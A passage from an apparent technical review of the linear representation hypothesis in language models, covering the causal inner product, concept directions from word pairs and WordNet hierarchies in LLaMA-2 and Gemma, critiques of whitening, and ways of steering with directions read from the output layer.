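Even if a basis of mutually orthogonal concepts exists, the entries of D are a convention. A symmetric 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 8.39 million free entries, and requiring 4,096 directions to be mutually orthogonal determines all but 4,096 of them, which are the entries of D. Changing these keeps the basis concepts orthogonal but changes their lengths, and therefore the angles of any direction that combines several concepts. For example, the step from "king" to "reine" changes both gender and language. Its cosine with the gender direction is 0.71 under the standard choice of D, but would be 0.45 if we made the language direction twice as long. Park and colleagues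 say they have no principle for choosing D.

### Twenty-seven concepts

LLaMA-2 7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and its unembedding vectors have 4,096 dimensions. Park and colleagues collected 641 word pairs for 27 concepts, ten of which concern verb forms. Many of the pairs come from BATS, but ChatGPT-4 generated the pairs for eight concepts, including the four that involve translation.

| Concept | Example | Pairs |
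|---|---|---|
| noun to plural | album, albums | 63 |
| English to French | April, avril | 46 |
| frequent to infrequent | bad, terrible | 32 |
| country to capital | Austria, Vienna | 15 |
| thing to part | bus, seats | 13 |
| male to female | actor, actress | 11 |
| pronoun to possessive | he, his | 4 |

Both words of a pair must be single tokens. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so it has no unembedding vector for the whole word, and the team had to leave such words out. They could not avoid tokens that are also pieces of other words. The French words "bas" and "est" are also the beginnings of "basalt" and "estuary", so their vectors reflect both uses. Park and colleagues say this adds a lot of noise.

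They estimate each concept's direction by averaging the difference vectors of its pairs. This requires no inner product, and equivalent versions of a model give equivalent averages. To test whether the pairs share a direction, they use the causal inner product to project each pair's difference onto the average of the other pairs' differences. Leaving the pair out is essential because including it would partly align the average with its difference even if the pairs shared no direction. For example, eleven difference vectors of equal length, all at right angles to each other, would each have a cosine of 0.30 with their average.

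For comparison, they projected the differences between 100,000 random pairs of words. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the counterfactual pairs lined up with their concept's direction much more closely than the random pairs did. The exception was "thing to part", which they don't explain. These pairs may not fit the definition, because a bus also has wheels and windows, and changing "bus" to "seats" does not change one factor while leaving everything else alone. Changing a country to its capital doesn't either, but those pairs do share a direction.

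A shared direction does not prove that the pairs isolate the intended concept. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, object that "king" and "queen" differ in more than gender. They also start with different letters and are neighbouring cards in a deck. Averaging removes differences that vary from pair to pair, since "actor" and "actress" share neither the letters nor the cards, but it can't remove a difference that most of the pairs have in common. For example, "April" and "avril" differ in capitalization as well as language, and "bad" and "terrible" differ in frequency as well as strength.

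Nguyen and Leng also object that many concepts have no word pairs. For example, no single token makes "The earth is flat" untrue. They instead use pairs of contrasting prompts, such as a truthful and an untruthful one. They subtract the model's internal activations for one prompt from those for the other, scale each difference to length 1, and add the results. If the scaled differences follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution (a counterpart of the bell curve for directions) around the true direction, the sum gives the maximum-likelihood estimate of that direction.

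This handles truthfulness but loses the exact link to log-odds. The ambiguity also now comes from the prompts instead of the words, and two prompts can differ in even more ways than two words. The choice of length matters too, and Nguyen and Leng try both Euclidean length and a length based on K. At the last layer, the length based on K measures how much a difference changes the centred logits, so, unlike Euclidean length, it gives the same estimate for every equivalent version of the model.

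### Angles between the concepts

Park and colleagues next computed the causal inner product for every pair of concepts and plotted the absolute values as a heatmap. Most were close to zero. The larger values formed blocks, mainly among the ten verb concepts and among the four language pairs.

Some of this overlap is unavoidable. The step from "add" to "adding" plus the step from "adding" to "adds" equals the step from "add" to "adds", and three directions related in this way can't all be orthogonal. Other overlaps seem to reflect spelling. The direction from lower to upper case overlaps with all the language pairs except French to Spanish. Park and colleagues suggest that this is because French and Spanish have similar capitalization rules, while German capitalizes all nouns and English has its own conventions. The overlap is a real property of the word pairs, but it shows that "English to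 French" here means a list of translations and everything that goes with them.

How much the values near zero prove is disputed, because whitening tends to make even random directions nearly orthogonal.

The appendix offers what looks like a separate check. For separable concepts, the dot products of the 32,000 unembedding vectors with the two steering vectors turn out to be uncorrelated, as the theory assumes. But the covariance between those dot products is

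(K⁻¹w)ᵀK(K⁻¹z) = wᵀK⁻¹z,

which is the quantity in the heatmap. The check therefore had to agree with the heatmap, and it isn't additional evidence for the assumption.

Surprisingly, most separable concepts in LLaMA-2 were also nearly orthogonal under the Euclidean inner product. The causal inner product still did better in some cases. The direction from frequent to infrequent words had large Euclidean products with many concepts it should be separable from, and the causal products were much smaller. English to French showed the opposite pattern, with small Euclidean products with the other language pairs but large causal products with French to German and French to Spanish, which also involve French.

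In Google's Gemma-2B, the causal inner product still captured the meaning of the concepts, but the Euclidean one did not. Park and colleagues suggest that this may be because Gemma ties its input and output vectors, which makes their origin meaningful. It's hard to see how the origin could matter, since concept directions are differences between vectors and do not depend on it. Weight tying may instead have stretched the vectors in some directions. Tying also makes Gemma's Euclidean angles the same in every equivalent tied version of the model, but the angles are still not informative about these concepts.

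Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, seek an explanation in gradient descent for why the Euclidean product works as well as it does in LLaMA-2. They study a simplified part of next-token prediction, in which the context rules out one value of a concept. Pushing the probability of the excluded words towards zero requires ever larger dot products between context and token vectors. If the vectors start out mutually orthogonal and equally long, gradient descent makes all the token differences for the concept parallel and also aligns them with the difference between the contexts. In that case w itself can serve as the steering vector, as we would expect if the Euclidean product were causal.

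In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between the context and token directions of the same concept was between 0.97 and 0.99. Jiang and colleagues then measured the average difference between the context vectors of French sentences and their Spanish translations in LLaMA-2. It aligned better with the relevant token directions than with the others, but the cosines were much lower than in the simulations. So training probably favours some of the equivalent versions, as Park and colleagues' results also suggest. But the theorem covers only a small part of the training problem, and the Gemma result shows that the preference is not reliable.

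### French and Spanish texts

To test the measurement theorem on real text, Park and colleagues sampled passages from Wikipedia (218 French and 214 Spanish, according to the appendix) and computed h(x)·w for the direction from French to Spanish. The theorem predicts a negative value when the model assigns more probability to French words than to Spanish ones, and a positive value when it does the reverse. This direction separated the two sets of passages as predicted, but the direction from male to female didn't separate them.

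The passages were not translations of each other, and nobody fitted the direction to them, so this is a fair test of whether an average over 35 word pairs carries over to ordinary text. The test also requires no inner product. However, telling French from Spanish is an easy task, because a model has to choose words from the right language to predict text in either one.

### From "king" to "queen"

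For the intervention test, ChatGPT-4 wrote prompts whose next word should be "king", and the team kept 15 for which "king" was LLaMA-2's top prediction. They added αK⁻¹w to the context vector, where α is now the strength of the intervention, and raised α from 0 to 0.4. When w was the direction from male to female, the log-odds of "queen" against "king" rose and those of "King" against "king" hardly moved. When w was the direction from lower to upper case, the log-odds of "King" rose and those of "queen" hardly moved. The direction from French to Spanish changed neither.

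The intervention adds αK⁻¹w to the last context vector, so we can calculate its effect without running the model. It changes the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by α(K⁻¹w)·(u_queen − u_king), which doesn't depend on the prompt. The results for the 15 prompts therefore differ only in their starting log-odds. The plots provide more evidence about the geometry of the unembedding matrix, but none about how the earlier layers use the concept.

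The prompt does matter for which word comes out on top. For "Long live the", the two most likely next words were as follows.

| Strength α | Most likely | Second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | king | King |
| 0.1 | Queen | queen |
| 0.2 | queen | Queen |
| 0.3 | queen | Queen |
| 0.4 | queen | Queen |

At 0.4, "lady" and "woman" came third and fourth, and "king" had dropped out of the top five. The theorem doesn't constrain such words, because it covers only the odds within pairs. A word outside them can rise or fall depending on its own dot product with the steering vector.

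The results for "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a" were less clear. At a strength of 0.4, the top word was "woman", with "queen" second. At 0.2 it was "her", which Park and colleagues count among the words that reflect the concept. But "her" was already the fourth most likely token before the intervention, when it was probably the beginning of "hereditary". The steering vector raises the token's probability because of its use as a pronoun, even if it begins another word in this sentence.

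These results all concern the last layer. Lee and colleagues stress that the proofs don't cover earlier layers, although researchers often cite them to justify linear methods there. Experiments also tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle of a network. In one study that Lee and colleagues cite, probing and steering for traits such as sycophancy and truthfulness worked best at layer 15 of 28. It is still an open problem why the theory applies to the last layer but the best results come from the middle. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the related point that the causal inner product belongs to the fixed space of output tokens, and proposes a different inner product for representations that depend on the input.

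### Later tests of the causal inner product

The most direct follow-up, *When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), extends the method to four Germanic and four Romance languages, with a direction for each of the 28 possible pairs in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. In Qwen3-4B, the paper's main focus, most pairs had a clear direction, but closely related languages such as Dutch and Swedish had a weaker one. Directions for pairs with no language in common were mostly close to orthogonal under the causal inner product.

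Marinov and colleagues take this as a sign that languages are largely separable, but the definition of causal separability does not quite support that. A word can't be both French and Spanish, so English to French and German to Spanish are not causally separable. A simpler explanation also fits. If the eight languages were all equally far apart, two directions without a shared language would be exactly orthogonal, and two with a shared language would have a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5. Marinov and colleagues report that departures from this pattern follow linguistic similarity. For instance, the direction from Italian to Portuguese partly separates French texts from Spanish ones.

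Translations are only approximate counterfactual pairs. The interventions shifted the log-odds in the expected direction but gave only limited control over the text that the models then generated.

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) provides another kind of evidence for whitening the unembedding matrix. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reconstruct each vector from a few, ideally interpretable, features. Training one on whitened LLM unembedding vectors produced interpretable features, while the features from the raw vectors seemed to have no coherent meaning. This doesn't show that whitening works by making separable concepts orthogonal, since it could also help the autoencoder by preventing any one direction from dominating its error.

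Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) tried to tell these two explanations apart in *Concepts Whisper*. They used rotations to map concept directions from one language to another, with and without whitening, in 17 models and four language pairs. As a control, they whitened with a matrix that stretches space by the same factors as the real one but along random directions. Real whitening beat plain rotation in 50.3% of cases and the random version beat it in 51.0%, a difference well within chance (p = 0.95).

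So neither the particular directions in K nor whitening itself helped. This counts against one hoped-for use of the causal inner product, but it does not test the claim about separable concepts. Acharya and colleagues used a slightly different matrix. They did not subtract the mean of the unembedding vectors, which makes the inner product depend on the shift. They also added a small multiple of the identity to the result, which makes the inner product depend on A. They report that subtracting the mean made little difference to their other main finding.

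That finding concerns where concepts lie relative to the directions in which the unembedding vectors vary most. In the four models they tested for this, differences between token vectors lay mostly in high-variance directions. Directions computed from context vectors tended toward low variance in all 17 models, and more so than random directions in 13 of them. They present this as a surprise, though the theory of Park and colleagues predicts something like it. In that theory, the steering vector for w is K⁻¹w, which shrinks the high-variance parts of w and enlarges the low-variance parts. The high-variance directions depend on A, however, so an equivalent version of the same model need not show this pattern.

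## Concepts without an opposite and word hierarchies in Gemma and LLaMA-3

Word pairs such as "king" and "queen" give a direction for gender because the two words differ in little else. No word differs from "dog" only in not being an animal, so "is an animal" has no obvious difference vector. Averaging the vectors of all animals doesn't solve the problem, because adding the same vector to every word's vector changes the average but not the model's probabilities.

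In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) extend the theory of the previous section to concepts without an opposite, such as "is an animal". They describe a concept by the set of tokens that have the attribute, which here includes "dog" and "owl". The concept "mammal" is subordinate to "animal" because every token in the mammal set is also in the animal set.

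### The origin and the length

They work in whitened coordinates, in which the estimated causal inner product is the ordinary dot product. With K as before and ū for the mean unembedding vector, token y gets the vector

g_y = K^(−1/2)(u_y − ū),

and K^(1/2) multiplies every context vector. This is one of the equivalent versions of the model.

A unit vector w represents "is an animal" if adding a positive multiple of it to the context vector makes animals more likely without changing the odds between any two animals or any two other tokens. Adding w changes the log-odds of "dog" against "owl" by w·(g_dog − g_owl), so this product must be zero. All animals therefore have the same dot product with w. All other tokens also have the same dot product with w, which is lower than that of the animals by some amount b.

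Adding a vector s to every g_y adds w·s to both values, so only the gap b between them is identifiable. Park and colleagues choose the origin that puts the other tokens at 0 and the animals at b. Each concept imposes one condition on the origin, so d concepts with linearly independent directions determine it. In practice, they use the vocabulary mean as the origin, which makes the average token the opposite of "is an animal". If 1% of tokens are animals, this puts the animals at 0.99b and everything else at −0.01b, which is close enough to b and 0.

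The concept's vector is v = bw, which has length b. Adding v to the context vector raises the log-odds of every animal against every other token by b². Like the angles in the previous section, b is the same in every equivalent version of the model but depends on the choice to weight all tokens equally in K.

An exact vector of this kind would have 2,048 entries, and its dot product with each of Gemma-2B's 256,000 token vectors would have to be one of just two values. Park and colleagues don't expect training to achieve that. They predict only that the dot products cluster around b for animals and around 0 for other tokens, with a spread that is small compared with b.

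They estimate the vector by looking for a direction along which the animals' vectors lie far from the origin but close to one another. Linear discriminant analysis gives this direction as C⁻¹m, where m is the average of the animals' whitened vectors and C is their covariance matrix. Most categories have too few words to estimate C well in 2,048 dimensions, so they blend the estimate of C with a multiple of the identity matrix. They rescale the result so that its length equals the animals' average projection onto it. The average m would also work as an estimate, but the words' projections onto it vary more.

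### Animal, mammal and bird

Suppose a two-dimensional model has every mammal at (2, 0), every bird at (0, 2) and all other tokens at (0, 0), in coordinates where the causal inner product is the dot product. The direction for mammals must have a dot product of 0 with the birds, so it is (1, 0). The gap between mammals and other tokens along this direction is 2, so the mammal vector is (2, 0). The bird vector is (0, 2) for the same reason. The direction for animals must have the same dot product with mammals and birds, so it is (1, 1)/√2. The gap between animals and other tokens is √2, so the animal vector is (1, 1).

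| Added to the context vector | Logits of mammals | Logits of birds | Other logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal, (1, 1) | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Mammal, (2, 0) | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Mammal minus animal, (1, −1) | +2 | −2 | 0 |

The offset from animal to mammal, (1, −1), is orthogonal to the animal vector. Park and colleagues prove that this holds for every category and subcategory with exact vectors. The offset separates mammals from other animals, and adding the animal vector must not affect that contrast, so the causal inner product makes the two orthogonal. They derive three more statements of the same kind:

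- The animal vector is orthogonal to the step from mammal to bird.
- The step from plant to animal is orthogonal to the step from mammal to bird.
- Successive steps down the hierarchy, such as organism to animal and animal to mammal, are orthogonal to each other.

A shorter argument works if the mammal vector is an average of the mammals' token vectors, as in the example. Every mammal is an animal, so each mammal's token vector has dot product v·v with the animal vector v. Their average does too, so the offset's dot product with v is zero. This argument uses only the fact that one set contains the other, which matters for the evidence below.

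Park and colleagues represent a choice among several categories as the polytope whose corners are the categories' vectors. In the example, mammal and bird give a line segment. Adding fish at (0, 0, 2) in a third dimension turns the segment into a triangle, and the animal vector becomes (⅔, ⅔, ⅔), which is perpendicular to the triangle. They prove that if the model can give k categories any combination of probabilities, the categories' vectors form a simplex, which generalizes the triangle to k corners. If the three vectors lay on one line, moving along that line could not make fish more likely without changing the odds between mammals and birds. In theory, all the tokens of a category also project onto the same corner.

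### Tests on 957 WordNet concepts

WordNet is a database of English words arranged in a hierarchy of synsets, or sets of synonyms. For each synset, Park and colleagues collected its words and those of every synset below it, then added plurals, verb tenses and capitalized forms. They kept the synsets with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, which left 593 noun synsets and 364 verb synsets.

They estimated each concept's vector from 70% of its words and projected the other 30% onto it, on a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other tokens. For most concepts, the held-out words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. The cosines between concept vectors also followed the hierarchy, with similar vectors for closely related categories such as mammals and birds. For nearly all the concepts, the offset from parent to child was nearly orthogonal to the parent's vector.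 LLaMA-3-8B, which they tested on nouns, gave largely the same results.

When they centred Gemma's vectors without whitening them, the offsets were no longer orthogonal to the parents.

They also calculated the effect of adding a unit-length contrast between two categories to the context vector. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over all pairs of words.

| Contrast added | Change in its own log-odds | Contrast within a subcategory | Change in its log-odds |
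|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The averages fit the theory well, but individual words vary. A change of one standard deviation (1.22) multiplies or divides the odds between a particular mammal and a particular reptile by 3.4.

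This table is weaker evidence than the held-out projections, because the vectors used to compute it were fitted to the same words. If a category has at most 2,048 words and their vectors are linearly independent, some direction has exactly the same dot product with all of them, whatever the words mean. The paper's plots of polytopes have the same weakness.

### Nonsense categories

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a forum post, that the same orthogonality and polytopes appear almost everywhere, including where they shouldn't. They reran the published code with three controls:

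- **Emotions.** ChatGPT listed words for joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. In the plots, joy words looked about as orthogonal to sadness as the animal categories had looked to one another, although the post expected opposites to point in opposite directions.
- **Nonsense.** Five categories of around 100 unrelated words each, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus", gave similar orthogonality and also formed a simplex.
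- **Random vectors.** Replacing Gemma's unembedding matrix with a random, untrained one still gave orthogonal vectors and polytopes for the animal categories.

These results are shown in plots, with hardly any measured values. The post's main number is the theoretical standard deviation of the cosine between two random directions in n dimensions, which is 1/√n, or 0.022 for Gemma's 2,048 dimensions.

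The objection to polytopes is hard to dispute. Any three points that are not on one line form a triangle, and a handful of points in 2,048 dimensions almost never line up. According to the post, one would need an astronomical number of random categories before one vector fell inside the polytope formed by the others. The triangle formed by mammals, birds and fish is therefore not evidence of anything about the model. A real test would check whether words not used in the fit cluster at the corners.

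### What whitening does to any vocabulary

The argument about orthogonality is strongest when the vocabulary is small. Let U be the matrix whose V rows are the centred unembedding vectors, so that K = UᵀU/V. The dot products between all pairs of whitened vectors then form the table

U K⁻¹ Uᵀ = V · U(UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀ = V·P,

where P is the orthogonal projection onto the space spanned by U's columns. Centring makes every column sum to zero. If there are d + 1 tokens in general position, the columns span d dimensions, which is the whole space of lists of d + 1 numbers that sum to zero. P is then the identity matrix minus 1/V in every entry, whatever the original vectors were. So every whitened vector has squared length d, and any two have a dot product of −1 and a cosine of −1/d. All pairs are equally far apart, which makes the tokens a regular simplex.

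For the three tokens of the running example, whose positions the probabilities leave undetermined, the simplex is an equilateral triangle.

In such a simplex, every made-up category behaves as the theory predicts. Take any m tokens and average their whitened vectors. Each member has a dot product of V/m − 1 with the average, which is also the average's squared length, and each non-member has −1. Any subgroup's average has the same dot product with the group's average as the members do, so the offset between them is exactly orthogonal to the group's vector. Golechha and colleagues make this point with six letters in six dimensions, grouped into invented categories such as "blegg" and "rube". (They treat the whitened letters as exactly orthogonal, but centring gives them cosines of −1/5. Their blegg vector also has to be an average instead of a sum.)

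Gemma-2B has 125 times as many tokens as dimensions, so P covers only a small part of the space, namely the subspace of centred logits that the model can produce. Specifying that subspace takes about 520 million numbers, so a lot of learned structure can remain after whitening.

What whitening still controls is the average. The squared entries of P always add up to d. If the whitened vectors are equally long, the root-mean-square cosine between different tokens must be

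√[ (V − d) / (d(V − 1)) ],

which is 0.022 for Gemma, the same as for random directions. So typical pairs of tokens are nearly orthogonal after whitening, with or without training. But a hundred animals could have cosines of 0.3 with one another and barely change this average, because they account for so few of the pairs. The objection explains why unrelated concepts look orthogonal, as most separable pairs did in LLaMA-2, but it doesn't tell us whether related words cluster.

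### The reply and the shuffled vocabulary

Park replied in a comment that the post's emotion plot was made without estimating a vector for joy. When both vectors were estimated from the post's word lists, the cosine between sadness and joy was 0.22, about ten times the typical value for random directions. The theory predicts a positive value because both are emotions and each vector represents how its words differ from the average token, not from the opposite emotion. But both lists also consist of English words, mostly nouns, and that alone may make them differ from the average token in a similar way.

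Park accepted that the original experiments lacked baselines, and the revised paper added several. The most useful one shuffles the unembedding vectors among the words. Whitening depends only on the set of vectors, so shuffling removes the link between vectors and word meanings but keeps every effect of whitening and high dimension.

| Test | Gemma's vectors | Shuffled vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Projection of held-out words onto their category's vector | Near 1 | Near 0 |
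| Cosine between sibling categories | Clearly positive | Near 0 |
| Cosine of offset and parent, all words used | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Cosine of offset and parent, separate 70% samples | Near 0 | About −0.2 |

The third row confirms part of the objection, since parent and offset are orthogonal even for meaningless categories, as long as one set of words contains the other. A reader's comment on the post makes the related point that the mammals in the plot of animals and mammals had already helped to define the animal axis.

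For the last row, Park and colleagues sampled 70% of the words separately for each category, so some of the child's words were no longer among the parent's. They conclude that the orthogonality reflects meaning, because it remained only with the real vectors. But the shuffled result follows from the number of shared words. Parent and child now share fewer, which for random vectors lowers the dot product of their averages relative to the parent's squared length. The expected cosine is −0.24 if the parent has twice as many words as the child, and −0.19 if it has three times as many. With Gemma's real vectors, the cosine stays near 0 because the words of a category share a component that any large sample will pick up. So this row mainly confirms what the held-out projections show more directly.

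Another baseline replaced the parent with a randomly chosen concept, and the cosine moved far from 0. This doesn't rule out an effect of high dimension either, because if two vectors v and z are orthogonal and equally long, the cosine between z − v and v is −0.71.

Only the tests in the first two rows separate learned structure from whitening, and Gemma passes both. They could be stricter. A random split can put "dog" in the sample used for fitting and "Dogs" among the held-out words, so all forms of a word should stay together. Shuffling only among nouns would show whether the shared component relates to animals or just to English nouns. The post's nonsense categories could serve the same purpose. If their held-out words also projected near 1, the result for animals would mean little.

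### Hierarchies from word statistics

Passing these tests shows that Gemma's vectors reflect the hierarchy, but not that the model has a special mechanism for it. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, propose that the pattern comes from how often words appear near each other. They found that a measure of co-occurrence, adjusted for how common the words are, falls roughly exponentially with distance in the WordNet hierarchy. In the curve fitted to their main example, the measure falls by a factor of about 3.4 with each additional step.

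They derive from this the geometry of word2vec vectors for a symmetric tree of words. The direction of greatest variation gives all the words the same sign. The next separates the two main branches, such as plants and animals, and later directions separate finer branches, such as birds and fish. They sampled up to 5,000 trees of 15 words from WordNet for each starting word, and compared the predicted directions with those in word2vec and Gemma-2B. Both matched the predictions much better than shuffled words did, and the conclusion for Gemma was the same with or without whitening. A component common to all English nouns couldn't explain the splits between branches, because it would affect both sides equally.

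Nava and Wyart then built vectors from the fitted curve alone and repeated Park and colleagues' test with separate 70% samples. The offsets were again nearly orthogonal to the parents, but not exactly so, even without noise. We would therefore expect near-orthogonality in Gemma even if it had learned only which words tend to occur together.

### A lattice of attributes

Park and colleagues' method works only for concepts whose members are single tokens, so it can't place Babe Ruth among baseball players, as *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out. Xiong's *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (March 2026) avoids this limit by using context vectors, and it defines concepts by their attributes instead of their members. Each attribute, such as "can fly" or "lays eggs", has a direction and a threshold. Objects above the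 threshold have the attribute, so each attribute corresponds to a half-space, and a concept is the region where several half-spaces overlap.

Such concepts form a lattice, meaning that any two have a most general concept below them (the meet) and a most specific one above them (the join). Xiong's proof of this applies to any table that records which objects have which attributes, including a random one. As with the polytopes, the lattice's existence is therefore not evidence about the model. That evidence has to come from how well the directions predict attributes and categories.

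Xiong tested this on WordNet concepts for animals, plants, food, events and cognition, with attributes that GPT-4o chose and assigned. Each object's vector was an average of last-layer vectors over the tokens of its names, so the test could include names with several tokens, such as "German shepherd". The table gives the range of F1 scores across the five domains and three models (LLaMA-3.1-8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B). F1 combines precision and recall, and is 100 for perfect predictions.

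| Task | Fitted directions | Averages | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the object have the attribute? | 69.7–83.2 | 50.1–68.4 | 45.0–50.1 |
| Is one concept a kind of the other? | 57.1–77.1 | 50.6–66.7 | 33.3–50.6 |

The fitted directions did best in every case except predicting which plant concepts were kinds of others in Mistral-7B, where averages scored 60.5 against 57.1 for the fitted directions.

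The evidence for the lattice operations is weaker. For horse and zebra, the top-ranked joins included "equid" and "ungulate", which is sensible. But the top-ranked meets were "horse", "pony" and "stallion", even though nothing is both a horse and a zebra. The scoring formulas for the two operations also seem to be swapped. Something that belongs to both concepts should have the attributes of both, so the meet should take the higher score for each attribute, but Xiong's formula takes the lower.

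## Steering a model with a direction read from its output layer

The dot product of a difference vector with h(x) measures how much more likely a model makes one token than another. Researchers who want to change the tokens' relative probability often add the same vector to h(x), treating the direction that measures a concept as the one that changes it. But the effect of adding it can depend on which of several equivalent versions of the model they use.

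### Measuring a preference and changing it

In the three-token example, u_a − u_b is (1, −1) and u_a − u_c is (2, 1). Adding α(1, −1) to h raises the log-odds of a against b by 2α and those of a against c by α. In the equivalent version made with the shift and A = diag(2, 0.5), these differences are (2, −0.5) and (4, 0.5). Adding α(u_a − u_b) there raises the log-odds of a against b by 4.25α and those of a against c by 7.75α. The two versions give identical probabilities before the intervention but different ones after it.

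Adjusting α can't fix this, because steering that raises token a relative to b lowers b relative to c in the original version but raises b relative to c in the other.

This happens because A multiplies difference vectors, while A⁻ᵀ multiplies context vectors and anything we add to them. To repeat the original intervention in the second version, we have to add A⁻ᵀ(1, −1) = (0.5, −2). Its dot products with (2, −0.5) and (4, 0.5) are 2 and 1, the same as in the original version.

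Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, the only rule that computes a steering vector from a probe direction w alone and agrees across all equivalent versions of the model is the one that always returns zero. The two-dimensional proof is short. Suppose the rule turns w = (1, 0) into (p, q). The matrix A with rows (1, s) and (0, t) leaves w unchanged, so the rule must return (p, q) again. But agreement across versions requires the steering vector to become A⁻ᵀ(p, q) = (p, (q − sp)/t). These two vectors are equal for every s and every non-zero t only if p and q are both zero.

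An inner product supplies the missing information. It gives us a matrix M that changes along with the coordinates, as K⁻¹ does for LLaMA-2, and we can then steer with Mw. Adding w itself is the same as using the identity matrix for M in whatever coordinates training happened to produce.

That choice of inner product is less arbitrary in some models than others. In an RMSNorm transformer whose learned normalization weights have been folded into the unembedding vectors, the only changes of basis still allowed are rotations and reflections, so adding w at the last layer has the same effect in every equivalent version of the model. But other inner products also give well-defined effects, and nothing so far shows that the identity is the best one.

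### Probe directions used as steering vectors

A probe direction and a steering vector are both stored as d numbers, so the format doesn't prevent researchers from using one as the other. Yao and colleagues audited published analyses for this kind of switch. Bhalla and colleagues, for example, add both steering vectors and probe weights to activations, and compare the two by cosine. Researchers also routinely estimate a direction at one layer and apply it unchanged at another, because both layers have d dimensions.

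The audit's best-known case is Arditi and colleagues' report that a single direction controls whether a model refuses a request. They subtracted one average activation from another to get a vector v. In one intervention they added v to the activations, which depends on its length as well as its direction, and in another they normalized v and projected it out, which depends only on its direction. Yao and colleagues accept that both interventions work, but argue that neither establishes the conclusion drawn from the two together, that there is one refusal direction.

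The projection also uses v in both roles. It replaces h with h − v(v·h)/‖v‖², which uses v first to measure h and then to change it. This requires an inner product, unlike the difference between averages, which consists of context vectors and transforms as they do.

According to Yao and colleagues, whether the switch is legitimate depends on which changes of coordinates the claim should hold under. If these are only rotations, reflections, translations and overall rescaling, one can compare a probe direction with a steering vector by cosine. Adding the probe's own coefficients requires excluding rescaling too, because doubling every unembedding vector and halving every context vector would turn the changes of 2α and α in the example into 8α and 4α.

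Calibration can remove the problem with scale. Li and colleagues' inference-time intervention, a method for making models more truthful, normalizes its direction and multiplies it by the standard deviation of the activations along that direction, so the step scales with the activations. The method still relies on Euclidean angles when the direction comes from a probe.

### A geometry that depends on the context

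Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, derive an inner product from the model's output probabilities. They start from the logarithm of the softmax's denominator,

c(h) = log Σ_k exp(h·u_k).

Differentiating it with respect to h gives

∇c(h) = Σ_k exp(h·u_k) u_k / Σ_k exp(h·u_k) = Σ_k p_k u_k.

This is the mean unembedding vector under the current probabilities, which we can write as m(h). To differentiate again, note that the derivative of p_k is p_k(u_k − m(h)). The second derivative of c is therefore

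F(h) = Σ_k p_k (u_k − m(h))(u_k − m(h))ᵀ,

the covariance of the unembedding vectors under the current probabilities. Statisticians call it the Fisher information matrix.

F(h) tells us how much a small step changes the output. Substituting the log-probabilities h·u_y − c(h) into the formula for the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives

KL(p_h, p_h′) = c(h′) − c(h) − m(h)·(h′ − h),

and for a small step Δ this is approximately ½ΔᵀF(h)Δ. That is half the variance of the changes in the logits, with each token weighted by its current probability. A step that changes all the logits equally costs nothing.

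Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, compared this approximation, carried back to earlier layers, with the measured divergence in 99 cases from 11 models. The ratio of measured to predicted divergence ranged from 0.948 to 1.224, with a median of 1.000. This comparison checks the calculus and the step sizes but not whether concepts have directions.

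F(h) changes with the coordinates in the same way as the covariance K from the causal inner product, so F(h)⁻¹w, like K⁻¹w, changes as a steering vector should. In a layer without biases, K is the special case F(0), because all tokens are equally likely at h = 0. Steering with K⁻¹w therefore uses the geometry at h = 0 in every context, even where some tokens are much more likely than others.

To justify choosing F(h) over K, which is also invariant, Picozzi cites Chentsov's theorem. It says that, apart from overall scale, only one metric on probability distributions is invariant under every transformation that preserves statistical information, and F(h) gives that metric. This is a good reason to use F(h) if the aim is to disturb the output distribution as little as possible. However, F(h) does not protect rare tokens, because they contribute little to the divergence.

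### Dual steering

Adding αw to h multiplies the probability of each token y by exp(αw·u_y) and then rescales the total to 1. This can raise the probability of a neutral token. Suppose "father" has probability 0.9, "friend" 0.09 and "mother" 0.01, and that "friend" lies halfway between the other two along w. When Euclidean steering (adding a multiple of w itself) has made "father" and "mother" equally likely, each has probability 0.34 and "friend" has 0.32. More steering lowers the probability of "friend" again, but the unintended increase at intermediate strengths is considerable.

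Park and colleagues propose moving the mean m(h) along w instead of moving h, and call this dual steering. The new context vector satisfies

m(h) = m(h₀) + t·w

for some number t. If the three words above don't lie on one line and w runs from "father" to "mother", this simply transfers probability t from one to the other and leaves "friend" at 0.09.

Here are several ways of making a and b equally likely in the running example.

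| Intervention | p(a) | p(b) | p(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.268 | 0.727 | 0.0049 |
| Add a multiple of u_a − u_b, original version | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.0055 |
| Add a multiple of u_a − u_b, equivalent version | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.0015 |
| Add a multiple of K⁻¹(u_a − u_b), either version | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.0055 |
| Dual steering along u_a − u_b, either version | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.0049 |

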